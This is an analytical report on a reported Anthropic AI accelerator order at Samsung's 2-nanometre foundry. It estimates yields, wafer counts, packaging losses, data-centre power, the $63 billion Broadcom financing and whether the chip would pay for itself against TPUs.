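Samsung could probably make 200,000 working chips if the designers include enough spare circuits to keep a chip usable despite a few defects. With those spares, and assuming one large processor per chip, the order would take very roughly 4,000 to 10,000 wafers, which is small for a modern plant. Without them, it could take more than 100,000 wafers at the yields the press has reported for Samsung's 2-nanometre process. Anthropic might still choose Samsung because TSMC has little room for new customers and because Samsung also makes the scarce memory the chip needs.

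### Why Anthropic might choose Samsung

Analysts cited by 钟 in July said customers had booked TSMC's 2-nanometre lines into 2028 or 2029. Anthropic would need most of its wafers then, on a realistic schedule. TSMC's previous generation, 3-nanometre, is also in short supply. Voltgrid News' *Samsung 2nm Reportedly Eyed for Graviton 6, Axion 3 Orders From 2028* (2026) cites brokerages' estimates that demand for 3-nanometre wafers exceeds supply by about 600,000 this year. TSMC should have about 40 percent more 3-nanometre capacity in 2027, but forecasters expect Nvidia to take 55 to 60 percent of the output.

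The shortage doesn't fully explain the choice, because the first run is so small. If it took 7,000 wafers, it would be about 1 percent of the 3-nanometre shortfall, and Broadcom, a large TSMC customer, could perhaps have made room in its own allocation. Later orders are a better reason, since ASIC projects typically run to millions of chips, according to Design & Reuse. Engineers can't simply move a finished layout to another foundry, so a company that hopes to order millions later should start with one that will have room for them.

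Samsung's spare capacity may not last either. In June, TrendForce (2026) relayed a Nikkei report that available capacity was drawing customers to Samsung even though its yields trailed TSMC's. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* that the foundry could be running near full capacity in the second half of the year. That would give Anthropic a reason to approach a foundry long before it had a finished design.

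Samsung can also supply the processor, the memory and the packaging together. *Samsung's Advantage Over TSMC As A Foundry Rival Expands* (Sohail, 2026) argues that this lets Samsung adjust a chip's layout, power supply and cooling to suit the memory, while TSMC would have to coordinate with an outside memory maker. The benefit is real but easy to overstate, since Nvidia leads the market and has for years combined processors made by TSMC with other companies' memory.

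Access to memory may matter more than this coordination. In March, AMD and Samsung signed a memorandum on HBM4 supply in which they also agreed to discuss a foundry partnership, according to Reuters' *Samsung Elec and AMD sign MoU on AI memory, explore foundry partnership* (2026). According to a headline that Design & Reuse carried in October, AMD's chief executive had visited Samsung for memory, and Samsung wanted foundry orders in return. Anthropic would need about 1.6 million memory stacks for the reported first run. If Samsung offers memory to companies that also buy processors from it, Anthropic might accept a less proven foundry to get the stacks.

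Another reason is that Anthropic depends heavily on TSMC. Anthropic rents or buys chips from several companies, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. TechSpot reported that some of TSMC's customers were turning to Samsung to reduce their risk amid global uncertainty. In July, institutional investors quoted by TechNews 科技新報 saw the rumoured Anthropic order as part of a wider search for a second source.

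Samsung's stake in Anthropic is the weakest of these reasons. It gives Samsung some incentive to offer good terms, but SK hynix and Micron invested in the same round.

### Why it might choose TSMC instead

The main objection to Samsung is its yield, and the second is its lack of experience with chips of this kind. Its early 2-nanometre orders included its own Exynos 2600 phone processor and cryptocurrency-mining chips for the Chinese companies MicroBT and Canaan, according to TrendForce. Both kinds of chip are much smaller than a typical data-centre accelerator, and small chips are far easier to make without defects.

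Broadcom's experience is also mostly with TSMC, which makes OpenAI's Jalapeño and has made Google's TPUs. Broadcom's July memorandum with Samsung covers 2-nanometre manufacturing, but its foundry section names only wireless communications chips, according to the press release text in TelecomTV's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom expand strategic collaboration across memory and foundry tech*. Yang likewise mentioned chips for high-speed data transfer. In October, Liang (2026) still called Broadcom's 2-nanometre orders "potential" in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*.

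Google's reported plan for a future TPU, code-named Icefish, suggests a cautious way to use Samsung. According to TechNews' *消息指台積電持續生產 Google TPU 邏輯核心，三星 2 奈米則代工元件* (2026), TSMC would continue to make the logic core, which does the arithmetic, and Samsung would make another component on its 2-nanometre process. If Samsung's part ran into trouble, Google could replace it without redesigning the core. Anthropic, however, would reportedly have Samsung make the whole processor. A failure would be expensive but wouldn't stop Anthropic's service, since it can keep running Claude on other companies' chips.

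### What Samsung would gain

Making a successful accelerator for Anthropic would help Samsung's reputation more than its revenue. TSMC's foundry revenue is about 11 times Samsung's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. Zafar relayed a claim that Anthropic's order would turn the foundry's deficit into growth, but 7,000 wafers would occupy Samsung's new Texas plant for only about four days at its planned capacity. The claim makes sense only if much larger orders follow, from Anthropic or from companies that choose Samsung after seeing Anthropic's chip succeed.

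Samsung does not report its foundry's profit or loss separately, so the size of the foundry's current losses is unknown. In October 2025, Samsung said the losses had narrowed significantly and orders had reached a record, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics* (2025). A HardverFokusz.hu headline from this September said the losses could shrink considerably.

Samsung can easily afford foundry losses. In the third quarter of 2026, the division that contains both the memory business and the foundry made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on sales of 147.1 trillion (박, 2026, *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*). *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026) attributed the company's record revenue to demand for AI chips. A foundry loss of one trillion won would have been less than 1 percent of the division's operating profit. Samsung can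 therefore keep improving its process, or offer low prices to win a customer, for longer than an independent foundry in its position could.

Samsung also has a growing list of customers. Voltgrid News reported that Samsung, in its 29 October results release, said new orders still centred on 2-nanometre chips for high-performance computing, with unnamed major cloud companies among the customers. The newest customer came through Faraday, a Taiwanese chip designer. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry Taps Taiwan Partner Faraday* describes the order as being for a 2-nanometre cloud AI chip.

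| Customer | Chip | Reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | AI6 | $16.5 billion contract | Tom's Hardware |
| Tesla | AI5 | Design finished; production shared with TSMC | Zafar, TrendForce |
| Nvidia | Groq inference chips | Order won; process not given | 钟 |
| DeepX | AI chips | In the 2-nanometre backlog | 钟 |
| MicroBT and Canaan | Mining chips | Orders won | TrendForce |
| Faraday's client | Cloud AI chip | Deal won | Design & Reuse |
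| Google | Part of a TPU | In talks | TechNews |
| Google | Axion server processor | Under consideration | Voltgrid News |
| Amazon | Graviton 6 server processor | Under consideration | Voltgrid News |
| AMD | Server or PC processors from 2028 | In talks | TrendForce |

Tesla dominates the firm orders. Its AI6 contract alone is worth about 25 trillion won at July's exchange rate, half of the reported 2-nanometre backlog of nearly 50 trillion won. Nvidia's Groq chips may not be part of that backlog, since 钟 mentions them as an order but leaves them out of the list of 2-nanometre customers.

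### The transistor in Samsung's 2-nanometre process

Current in a transistor flows through a strip of silicon called the channel, and a voltage on the nearby gate turns the current on or off. In older, flat transistors, the gate lay on top of the channel. As engineers made channels shorter, more current leaked through the silicon underneath, where the gate had little effect. To reduce this leakage, they raised the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides, a design called the FinFET.

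Samsung's SF2 process uses the next design, the gate-all-around transistor. Its channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet completely. This lets the transistor switch off more fully, so it can work at a lower voltage. Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so a reduction from 0.75 to 0.70 volts would cut that energy by about 13 percent. Designers can also use wider sheets where they need speed and narrower ones where they want to save power.

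The foundry makes the sheets roughly as follows:

1. It grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer.
2. It cuts the layers into narrow strips and builds a temporary gate across them.
3. It grows the two ends of each transistor, between which the current will flow.
4. It removes the temporary gate and etches away the silicon-germanium, so that the silicon sheets hang between the two ends.
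5. It coats every sheet with a very thin insulator and fills the remaining gaps with the metal of the gate.

The last two steps are especially difficult because the gaps are only about 10 nanometres high. A little leftover silicon-germanium or a bubble in the metal can ruin a transistor, and a large accelerator has around 100 billion of them. Samsung began using this design in 2022 with its 3-nanometre process, about three years before TSMC, but the head start has not given it better yields.

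SF2 is the name of both the process family and its first version. Samsung said in October 2025 that it had begun mass production with the first version, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics*. The second version, SF2P, is meant to be faster and use less power. S&P Global (2026) reported in May that mobile chip production on SF2P should begin in the second half of the year. AMD had already run sample tests on SF2P, according to TrendForce.

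The October reports mention only SF2. If that refers to the first version, the Anthropic chip would enter service around 2028 or 2029 on a process with at least two newer versions. Samsung would have had more time to reduce defects, but the chip would use more power than it would on SF2P. The reported figures already look inefficient, so SF2P would be the more natural choice, and "SF2" may be just the family name.

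### What low-NA EUV means

The "Low-NA EUV" in HardverFokusz.hu's article may sound like a special feature, but chip makers have used it in volume production since about 2019. The extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and mirrors focus it onto the wafer. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. A wider cone resolves finer detail:

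smallest line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ NA

The factor k depends on the printing technique. With k at 0.3, a low-NA machine (NA 0.33) can print lines about 12 nanometres wide, and a newer high-NA machine (NA 0.55) can print lines about 7 nanometres wide. Foundries can also make finer patterns on a low-NA machine by printing a layer in two or more passes, but each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error.

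Low-NA machines have an advantage for large processors because they can print an area of 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) in one exposure, twice as much as high-NA machines. An 800-square-millimetre processor fits in one low-NA exposure but would need two high-NA exposures joined very precisely.

### How I-Cube joins the processor and memory

Samsung's 2.5D packaging, I-Cube, places the processor and memory on a shared base. This base needs much finer wiring than a circuit board because it must carry the 8,192 data connections of eight HBM3E stacks, plus others for power and control.

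Samsung first makes the base, called an interposer. In one version of I-Cube, it is a thin sheet of silicon covered with fine wiring. In another, most of it is a cheaper material, with small pieces of silicon only where the processor connects to the memory. Samsung tests the processors while they are still on the wafer and cuts out the good ones. It then places a processor and its memory stacks face down on the interposer, lining up thousands of tiny solder bumps with the wiring, and heats the assembly to join the parts.

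Next, it fills the space between the bumps with resin to spread the mechanical stress. It then mounts the interposer on a larger and coarser base that will connect to the circuit board, and tests the complete package. Whoever builds the server later puts a cold plate on top to remove the heat.

The package's size is one of the main difficulties. A stack of HBM3E covers about 120 square millimetres, so eight stacks and an 800-square-millimetre processor would need nearly 1,800 square millimetres, more than twice what a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Samsung would have to join several exposures or use the version with small silicon pieces. A larger package also bends more as it heats up, because its materials expand at different rates, and this can break solder joints.

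HardverFokusz.hu also described a 2.1D technique, using organic bridges made of epoxy and copper, that Samsung is developing with Qualcomm. It did not connect the technique with Anthropic's chip.

### South Korea or Texas?

South Korea, the reported location, would be safer for a first run. Samsung already makes 2-nanometre chips there, while its plant in Taylor, Texas, received its first equipment only in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Samsung was aiming for trial production at Taylor by the end of 2026 and full production in 2027. A new plant usually starts with lower yields, even on a process that works elsewhere, because engineers have to adjust hundreds of steps to its machines.

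Construction at Taylor stalled in 2024 and 2025, reportedly because Samsung lacked committed customers and had poor yields on the process it planned to install. Tesla's AI6, the plant's main product, has slipped by about six months after a delayed engineering run. Further delays could also hold up a customer waiting behind Tesla.

But Taylor has more room to grow. Samsung's goal there is about 50,000 wafers a month, while Tom's Hardware describes new construction at Pyeongtaek, Samsung's largest Korean site, as mainly for memory. Samsung should be able to make a few thousand wafers for Anthropic in Korea, but an order for millions of chips might have to go to Texas. That could require more design work, because Samsung plans to install a third version of the process, SF2P+, at Taylor. Liang linked Broadcom's potential orders to the Taylor plant, which seems inconsistent with Korean production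 unless Anthropic's chip is an exception or would move to Taylor later.

Making the chip in Korea would reduce Anthropic's dependence on Taiwan, but making it at Samsung's Texas plant would also provide an American supply, which is politically attractive. Taiwan's N-2 rule restricts TSMC's overseas plants to processes at least two generations behind its newest, so customers who want the most advanced chips from an American factory may turn to Samsung. Fudzilla's *TSMC’s N-2 rule leaves US big tech snuffling around Samsung’s 2nm* (2025) named AMD and Google as possible customers for this reason. Samsung's lead in Texas may be temporary, since Voltgrid News reported that TSMC has filed plans for a 2-nanometre campus there.

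### What is known about Samsung's yield

The newest press figures put Samsung's 2-nanometre yield at 55 to 60 percent, but Samsung has published none of them. In August, Tom's Hardware wrote that yields were reportedly near 55 percent, below what the foundry needs to make a profit on advanced processes. Wccftech gave 60 percent and said Qualcomm required about ten points more. On 29 November, Voltgrid News traced the 60 percent figure to Wccftech's earlier reporting and noted that it had not come from Samsung.

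Three days later, Lee (2026) still treated yield as the deciding question in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*. The two 2026 figures suggest progress since early 2025, when TechPowerUp reported leaked yields of about 40 percent for Samsung's trial production and about 60 percent for TSMC's. But the 2026 figures differ by only five points and come from uncertain sources, so they don't show that the process improved this year.

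None of these reports specifies which chip the yield refers to, and the percentage means little without the chip's size. A defect ruins the chip it lands on, so for the same number of defects per wafer, the yield is lower when the chips are larger.

### A hypothetical order of 200,000 chips

Suppose that each of Anthropic's chips contains one processor die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer, with an area of 800 square millimetres. This size is an assumption, because none of the reports gives one. A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is:

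dies per wafer ≈ (wafer area ÷ die area) − (π × wafer diameter ÷ √(2 × die area))

The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. For a wafer 300 millimetres across, the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6, or about 64 complete dies.

If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a die, the yield is:

yield = exp(−defect density × die area)

The die's area is 8 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, it averages 0.8 defects, and the formula gives a yield of 45 percent. Each wafer then has about 29 good dies, so 200,000 chips take about 7,000 wafers. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the yield falls to 9 percent and the same order takes about 34,000 wafers, about five times as many.

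The result could be even worse if the 60 percent yield in the press reports is for a phone processor of 100 square millimetres. The formula would then give a defect density of about 0.51 per square centimetre. An 800-square-millimetre die has eight times the area, so its chance of having no defects would be 0.6 to the eighth power, or 1.7 percent. Samsung would get about one good die per wafer and need about 186,000 wafers to make 200,000 chips.

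That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because real defects tend to cluster. When several land on the same die, they ruin only one. Engineers often allow for this with a different formula, here with a moderate amount of clustering:

yield = 1 ÷ (1 + defect density × die area ÷ 2)²

With this formula, a 60 percent yield on the phone processor corresponds to about 9 percent on the large die, so the order would again need roughly 35,000 wafers. If the 60 percent was for a die of 800 square millimetres, 5,200 wafers would be enough. But the figure more likely comes from a smaller chip, because Samsung has no known 2-nanometre product of that size.

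### Spare circuits and smaller dies

A large accelerator can work even if its die has some defects. Most of the die consists of many copies of the same arithmetic and memory blocks, so designers can include more copies than the chip needs and switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 main processing blocks, but the top version of the chip uses only 132.

Suppose 640 of the chip's 800 square millimetres consist of 64 identical blocks, of which any 60 must work. The other 160 square millimetres must be free of defects. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, that essential part has a 62 percent chance of being free of defects, and there is a 96 percent chance that no more than four blocks are faulty. Multiplying the two gives a yield of 59 percent, compared with 9 percent if the whole chip had to be free of defects.

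A designer can also divide the processor into two dies of 400 square millimetres and join them in the package. A defect then wastes half as much silicon, as long as Samsung tests the dies before pairing them. A wafer also holds more than twice as many of the smaller dies, about 143 instead of 64, because less space is lost at the edge. But data has to cross between the dies, which takes power and some extra circuits.

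The table gives the number of wafers needed for 200,000 chips in each case, with the yield of a single die in brackets. It uses the random-defect formula and leaves out the area of the connections between dies.

| Defects per cm² | One large die, no spares | One large die with spares | Two half-size dies, no spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7,000 (45%) | 3,700 (85%) | 4,200 (67%) |
| 0.3 | 34,000 (9%) | 5,300 (59%) | 9,300 (30%) |
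| 0.51 | 186,000 (1.7%) | 9,000 (35%) | 21,600 (13%) |

Even the defect density inferred from a phone processor would be manageable with spares. Making the 9,000 wafers would take less than a week at Taylor's planned capacity, or most of a month on a hypothetical Korean line that makes 10,000 a month, though other customers would want part of that line. A design with two full-size dies per chip, like Nvidia's Blackwell, would need twice as many wafers.

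Spare blocks can't save every die. Some dies have no broken circuits but run too slowly or leak too much current, and a chip with a limit of 1,300 watts can't tolerate much leakage. Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so the customer pays for the bad dies unless it negotiates a price per working chip. Samsung could offer such a price to win Anthropic's order, which would shift the risk of low yields from Anthropic to Samsung.

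### Losses in packaging

Samsung would lose more chips when it joined the good processors to their memory. Suppose that attaching each component succeeds 99 percent of the time. With one processor and eight memory stacks, the chance that all nine work is 0.99⁹, or about 91 percent. Samsung would have to start about 219,000 packages to finish 200,000, which would raise the number of wafers in every case by almost 10 percent, so the 9,000 in the table would become about 9,900.

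When a package fails, its good parts are usually lost too, because removing a memory stack without damaging the rest is difficult. Failures would waste about 150,000 memory stacks at a success rate of 99 percent per component, and about 320,000 at 98 percent, equal to a fifth of the 1.6 million in the finished chips. Samsung can replace lost processors by making more wafers, but extra memory would have to come from a supply that its other customers also want. For a first run of this size, a small improvement in packaging could save more memory than Anthropic could easily buy elsewhere.

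## What would 200,000 chips add to Anthropic's computing, and would they pay?

If the October figures are correct, 200,000 chips would need about 400 megawatts, equal to roughly 3 percent of the capacity Anthropic has arranged with its other suppliers. Under the cost assumptions below, the chips would pay for themselves if they did at least 58 percent as much work as Google TPUs drawing the same power. The design cost of about $500 million matters much less than the chip's performance and useful life.

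### From chips to a data centre

At full load, the chips alone would draw:

200,000 × 1,300 watts = 260 megawatts

If the rest of the servers and the network add 30 percent to the chips' power use, the computing equipment needs 338 megawatts. If cooling and electrical losses add 20 percent to that, the whole site needs about 406 megawatts. Both percentages are assumptions. With 15 and 10 percent, the site would need about 330 megawatts, and with 50 and 30 percent, about 510.

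Two other sites give a rough check. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* says Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents from Elon Musk's SpaceX, has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power, or about 1,360 watts per GPU. Many of the GPUs are H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, so the site may need nearly twice as much power as its GPUs do. At that ratio, 200,000 of Anthropic's chips would need about 500 megawatts. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 megawatts implies much smaller overheads, and Anthropic's chips would then need between 280 and 360 megawatts.

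At full load all year, a 406-megawatt site would use about 3.6 billion kilowatt-hours, as much as more than 300,000 American homes.

If each chip had 288 gigabytes of memory and ran the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model with eight conversations of 128,000 tokens each, 200,000 chips could serve 1.6 million such conversations at once. But their raw 8-bit arithmetic would equal that of only about 46,000 Rubin GPUs, which would fit in a site of about 115 megawatts. Megawatts are therefore a poor measure of how much computing Anthropic would gain.

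### How that compares with Anthropic's other suppliers

Companies nevertheless announce their deals in gigawatts. Anthropic's largest deal, with Amazon, is for up to 5 gigawatts. Converge Digest calls that figure a ceiling over ten years and expects nearly 1 gigawatt to be running by the end of 2026.

Anthropic has two agreements for Google's TPUs. The first, from October 2025, covers up to one million TPUs and "well over a gigawatt" in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced a second agreement, with Google and Broadcom, for "multiple gigawatts" from 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* cites a Broadcom securities filing for a more exact figure of about 3.5 gigawatts, on top of the 1 gigawatt for 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking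 to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives 5 gigawatts for the second agreement without explaining the difference. The table uses 3.5 because that figure comes from a filing.

| Supplier | Chips | Capacity | Timing | 406 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by end of 2026 | 8% |
| Google | TPUs | Over 1 GW | 2026 | Up to 41% |
| Google and Broadcom | TPUs | About 3.5 GW | From 2027 | 12% |
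| AMD | MI450 series | 2 GW | First 1 GW in first half of 2027 | 20% |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | Up to 1 GW | | 41% |
| SpaceX (Colossus 1) | Nvidia GPUs | Over 300 MW | 2026 | Up to 135% |

The six lines add up to about 12.8 gigawatts, and 406 megawatts is 3 percent of that. The total leaves out SpaceX's later agreements and the cloud company CoreWeave, which hasn't disclosed the size of its deal. It also leaves out the data centres that the cloud company Fluidstack is having built for Anthropic, because they will house TPUs that the table may already count. Much of the 12.8 gigawatts isn't running yet.

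The percentages assume that the suppliers' gigawatts measure the power of whole sites, but this isn't clear from the announcements. If the 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs is IT load, the comparable figure for Anthropic's chips is 338 megawatts, or 10 percent. If it counts only the chips, the figure is 260 megawatts, or 7 percent. Dividing the 260 megawatts by a supplier's site power would understate the share of Anthropic's chips by about a third.

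### Capacity that Anthropic must pay for anyway

Anthropic disclosed the cost of these deals in October, in the S-1 filing for its stock market listing. Estimates of the total vary with what they include. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion, and separately lists up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for data-centre capacity under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Adding those would give about $800 billion, the headline total in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). In a November amendment, Anthropic raised its purchase and lease obligations to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

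Anthropic has already committed some of this money, which limits what it could save with its own chip. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The new chip would therefore save money only where it replaced capacity that Anthropic had not yet promised to buy. Anthropic will probably need such capacity because it is growing fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter.

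### How the $63 billion financing works

On the day the S-1 became public, 26 October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for Broadcom chips that Anthropic will use. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the arrangement, which has four main steps:

1. The lenders set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal, and lend it the money.
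2. The vehicle buys accelerators and networking equipment from Broadcom.
3. It leases the equipment to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders.

Anthropic gets the equipment without paying for it all at once, and Broadcom makes a sale. The lenders could lose money if Anthropic stops paying and the used equipment sells for less than the remaining debt. Broadcom reduces that risk by offering "residual value support" equal to the senior debt, which the vehicle must repay first. The senior debt is about $43.5 billion, or 69 percent of the total, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story.

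The exact terms of Broadcom's support and the amount it could actually lose are not public (황, 2026, *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*), but an earlier deal probably gives a good idea of the terms. In June, the investment firm Apollo, with Blackstone and several banks, committed $34.5 billion to a similar vehicle for more than 1 gigawatt of equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), if Anthropic defaults on that deal, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds of a sale go first to the senior lenders, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

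Suppose Anthropic defaulted when the vehicle owed $20 billion to senior lenders and $3 billion to junior ones, and the racks sold for $12 billion. The senior lenders would get all $12 billion from the sale and $8 billion from Broadcom. The junior lenders would get nothing from the sale. Because of that risk, their notes pay 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent for the largest group of senior notes. On $24 billion of senior notes, that difference comes to $660 million a year while the full amount is outstanding. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because the senior lenders also benefit from being repaid first.

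Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said the company was helping its AI customers "bridge the gap" between their cash flow and their upfront investments, SiliconANGLE reported. The Information called the June deal a risky way to boost demand for Broadcom's chips, since Broadcom has less money to fall back on than Nvidia. Together, the two deals could leave Broadcom supporting up to $72.5 billion of debt. The credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that several such deals in a short time would increase Broadcom's risk.

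### Could the money buy Anthropic's own chip?

The banks and Broadcom have not disclosed which chips the $63 billion will buy. In the press release they call the chips only XPUs, a name that could cover Google's TPU as well as a chip for Anthropic.

Most of the money probably pays for TPUs. According to the release, the deal is part of a capacity agreement that Broadcom had already announced, with deliveries from 2027. This matches the April agreement for 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs. At the June deal's price, $63 billion would buy about 1.8 gigawatts, roughly half the amount in the April agreement.

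The June deal is also evidence, though sources disagree about what equipment it covers. Converge Digest wrote that the equipment was separate from Google's TPUs, while Epoch AI and Forkast both identify it as TPUs. Epoch AI's account is more convincing because it traces each part of the debt and the company that owns the racks.

Anthropic's own chip is unlikely to be among the first deliveries in 2027, since even in the early case it would enter service in mid-2028. A later delivery could include it if the contract lets Anthropic change the type of chip, but nobody has reported such a clause. The financing therefore shows that Broadcom and Anthropic work closely together, but it adds little to the evidence for the reported chip.

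Lenders might also see Anthropic's chip as worse collateral than TPUs, because Google or another TPU user could take over a used TPU rack, while a chip designed around Claude might have no other buyer. 22V Research (2026) expects Broadcom's XPUs to make up more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade, which could happen even if Anthropic never makes its own chip.

### The cost of one chip

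Reuters' industry sources put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at about $500 million. That is $2,500 per chip for 200,000 chips, or $500 per chip for a million. Whether Anthropic could recover that cost also depends on its other costs. No one has published those for this chip, so everything in the table except the design cost is an assumption.

| Cost | Each of 200,000 chips | Each of 1,000,000 chips |
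|---|---|---|
| Design | $2,500 | $500 |
| Software | $1,500 | $300 |
| Silicon, memory and packaging | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Broadcom's margin | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Share of racks and network | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Electricity for five years | $7,100 | $7,100 |
| Total | $38,100 | $34,900 |

The software line assumes 200 engineers for two years at $750,000 a year each, including overheads. The $6,000 for making each chip consists of $900 for silicon, $4,000 for memory and $1,100 for packaging and testing. The silicon figure assumes 9,000 wafers at $20,000 each, which would be enough only if the design included spare circuits. Without spares, at the worst yield considered earlier, the silicon would cost $18,600 per chip. The memory figure assumes $500 per stack. If the shortage doubled that price, each chip would cost $4,000 more, as much as its share of the design and software costs combined.

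A chip running at full load all year would use about 11,400 kilowatt-hours. With the overheads above, the data centre would use about 17,800 kilowatt-hours per chip, which would cost about $1,420 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table covers five years because the TPU lease in the June deal lasts that long. It leaves out the cost of the building because TPUs drawing the same power would need one too.

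### The saving the project needs

Only the first two lines of the table are one-off costs. To recover them with 200,000 chips, each chip must save Anthropic $4,000 over a five-year life, or $800 a year, compared with buying the same computing elsewhere. With a million chips, each must save $800 over the full five years.

The June deal gives a price for the alternative. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt of IT load, enough TPU equipment to use the same power as one of Anthropic's chips and its share of the server, about 1.69 kilowatts, would cost $58,300. Five years of electricity brings that to $65,400. The break-even point is:

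$38,100 ÷ $65,400 ≈ 0.58

To break even, Anthropic's chip would therefore need to do 58 percent as much useful work as TPUs drawing the same power. If it did as much, each chip would save $27,300 over five years after all costs, or nearly $5.5 billion for all 200,000. If it did half as much, Anthropic would lose about $1.1 billion.

The result depends far more on the hardware cost than on the design cost. With no design cost, the break-even point would be 54 percent. If the hardware cost twice as much as assumed, the break-even point would be almost 100 percent, and Anthropic would gain nothing from a chip that merely matched the TPU. The benchmark is also approximate. The June deal covers somewhat more than 1 gigawatt, which would make TPUs cheaper and raise the break-even point. If the deal's gigawatt figure refers to site power, TPUs would be more expensive per unit of IT load, and the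 break-even point would fall to 49 percent.

Google's specifications don't give a power figure for its TPUs, so it is impossible to tell whether the reported chip would reach 58 percent. 22V Research puts recent rents per megawatt at about $16 million a year for Nvidia's Rubin systems and about $2 million a year for space in a building with a power supply. At those rates, renting 1.69 kilowatts of Rubin would cost about $27,000 a year, assuming the rent includes electricity. Running Anthropic's own chip in rented space would cost about $11,000 a year, or 41 percent as much.

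On the earlier estimates of Rubin's power, the reported chip would do only 32 to 41 percent as many 8-bit operations per watt as Rubin, so it would at best break even on work limited by arithmetic. It would do better at generating answers, which depends on memory speed. If Rubin's eight memory stacks deliver 16 to 24 terabytes per second, Anthropic's chip would have 46 to 88 percent as much memory bandwidth per watt. On these figures, Anthropic should use its own chips mainly to generate answers.

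### Cheaper inference, and other reasons to own a chip

If the chips matched TPUs, a successful first run would save Anthropic about $1.1 billion a year, or 1.5 percent of the $70.7 billion it is due to spend in the 12 months from October 2026. An inference chip would also help with only part of Anthropic's computing. According to Downing, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most of the rest to research and development. Research and development also uses some inference, because a model in reinforcement learning has to generate many attempts at each task, but no one has reported how much.

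Designing the chip and the models together could raise the saving by letting Anthropic keep more of the chip busy. At the TPU price, a 10 percent improvement in useful work would be worth about $6,500 per chip, which is more than the per-chip cost of design and software. But Anthropic can get part of this benefit without its own chip by designing its models to suit the chips it already rents.

Supply may be a better reason. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to Forlini. It therefore earned an average of about two dollars in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, though an additional chip might earn less. But if Anthropic had to turn customers away for lack of chips, even an inefficient chip could be profitable. Samsung's production lines and memory would add to what TSMC can supply. This argument would be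 weaker if the shortage eased before the chips arrived.

Anthropic also has reason to worry about relying on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing, own shares in it and compete with it. In the S-1, Anthropic warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders. Through Anthropic Direct, it will lease capacity from partners that find the sites and power and manage the data centres. A chip of its own would reduce its dependence on the three companies further, because it could buy more chips without a competitor's permission.

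The prospect of such a chip could also help Anthropic negotiate. A 1 percent discount on $50 billion of future purchases would repay the whole design cost, even if Anthropic never used the chip on a large scale. Anthropic would gain less leverage over Broadcom than over Google or Nvidia, because Broadcom would earn money from either chip. Its leverage is also limited while accelerators are scarce, because a supplier that loses an order from Anthropic can easily sell to someone else.

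Anthropic may also want to show what Claude can do. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports that the company is finding out how much its models can help it design its own AI chips. Halving the design cost would directly save a modest $1,250 per chip. Evidence that Claude can help design a working chip could be worth more, because Anthropic could sell the same design help to chip companies.

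### Obsolescence, idle chips and engineers' time

The calculation assumes that Anthropic's chip and the TPUs it is compared with are both useful for five years. If a better chip made only Anthropic's chip obsolete after three, its cost would rise from about $7,600 to $11,750 per year of use, and the break-even point would rise from 58 to 90 percent. Early obsolescence is a real risk for a chip that might enter service in 2029 with HBM3E memory.

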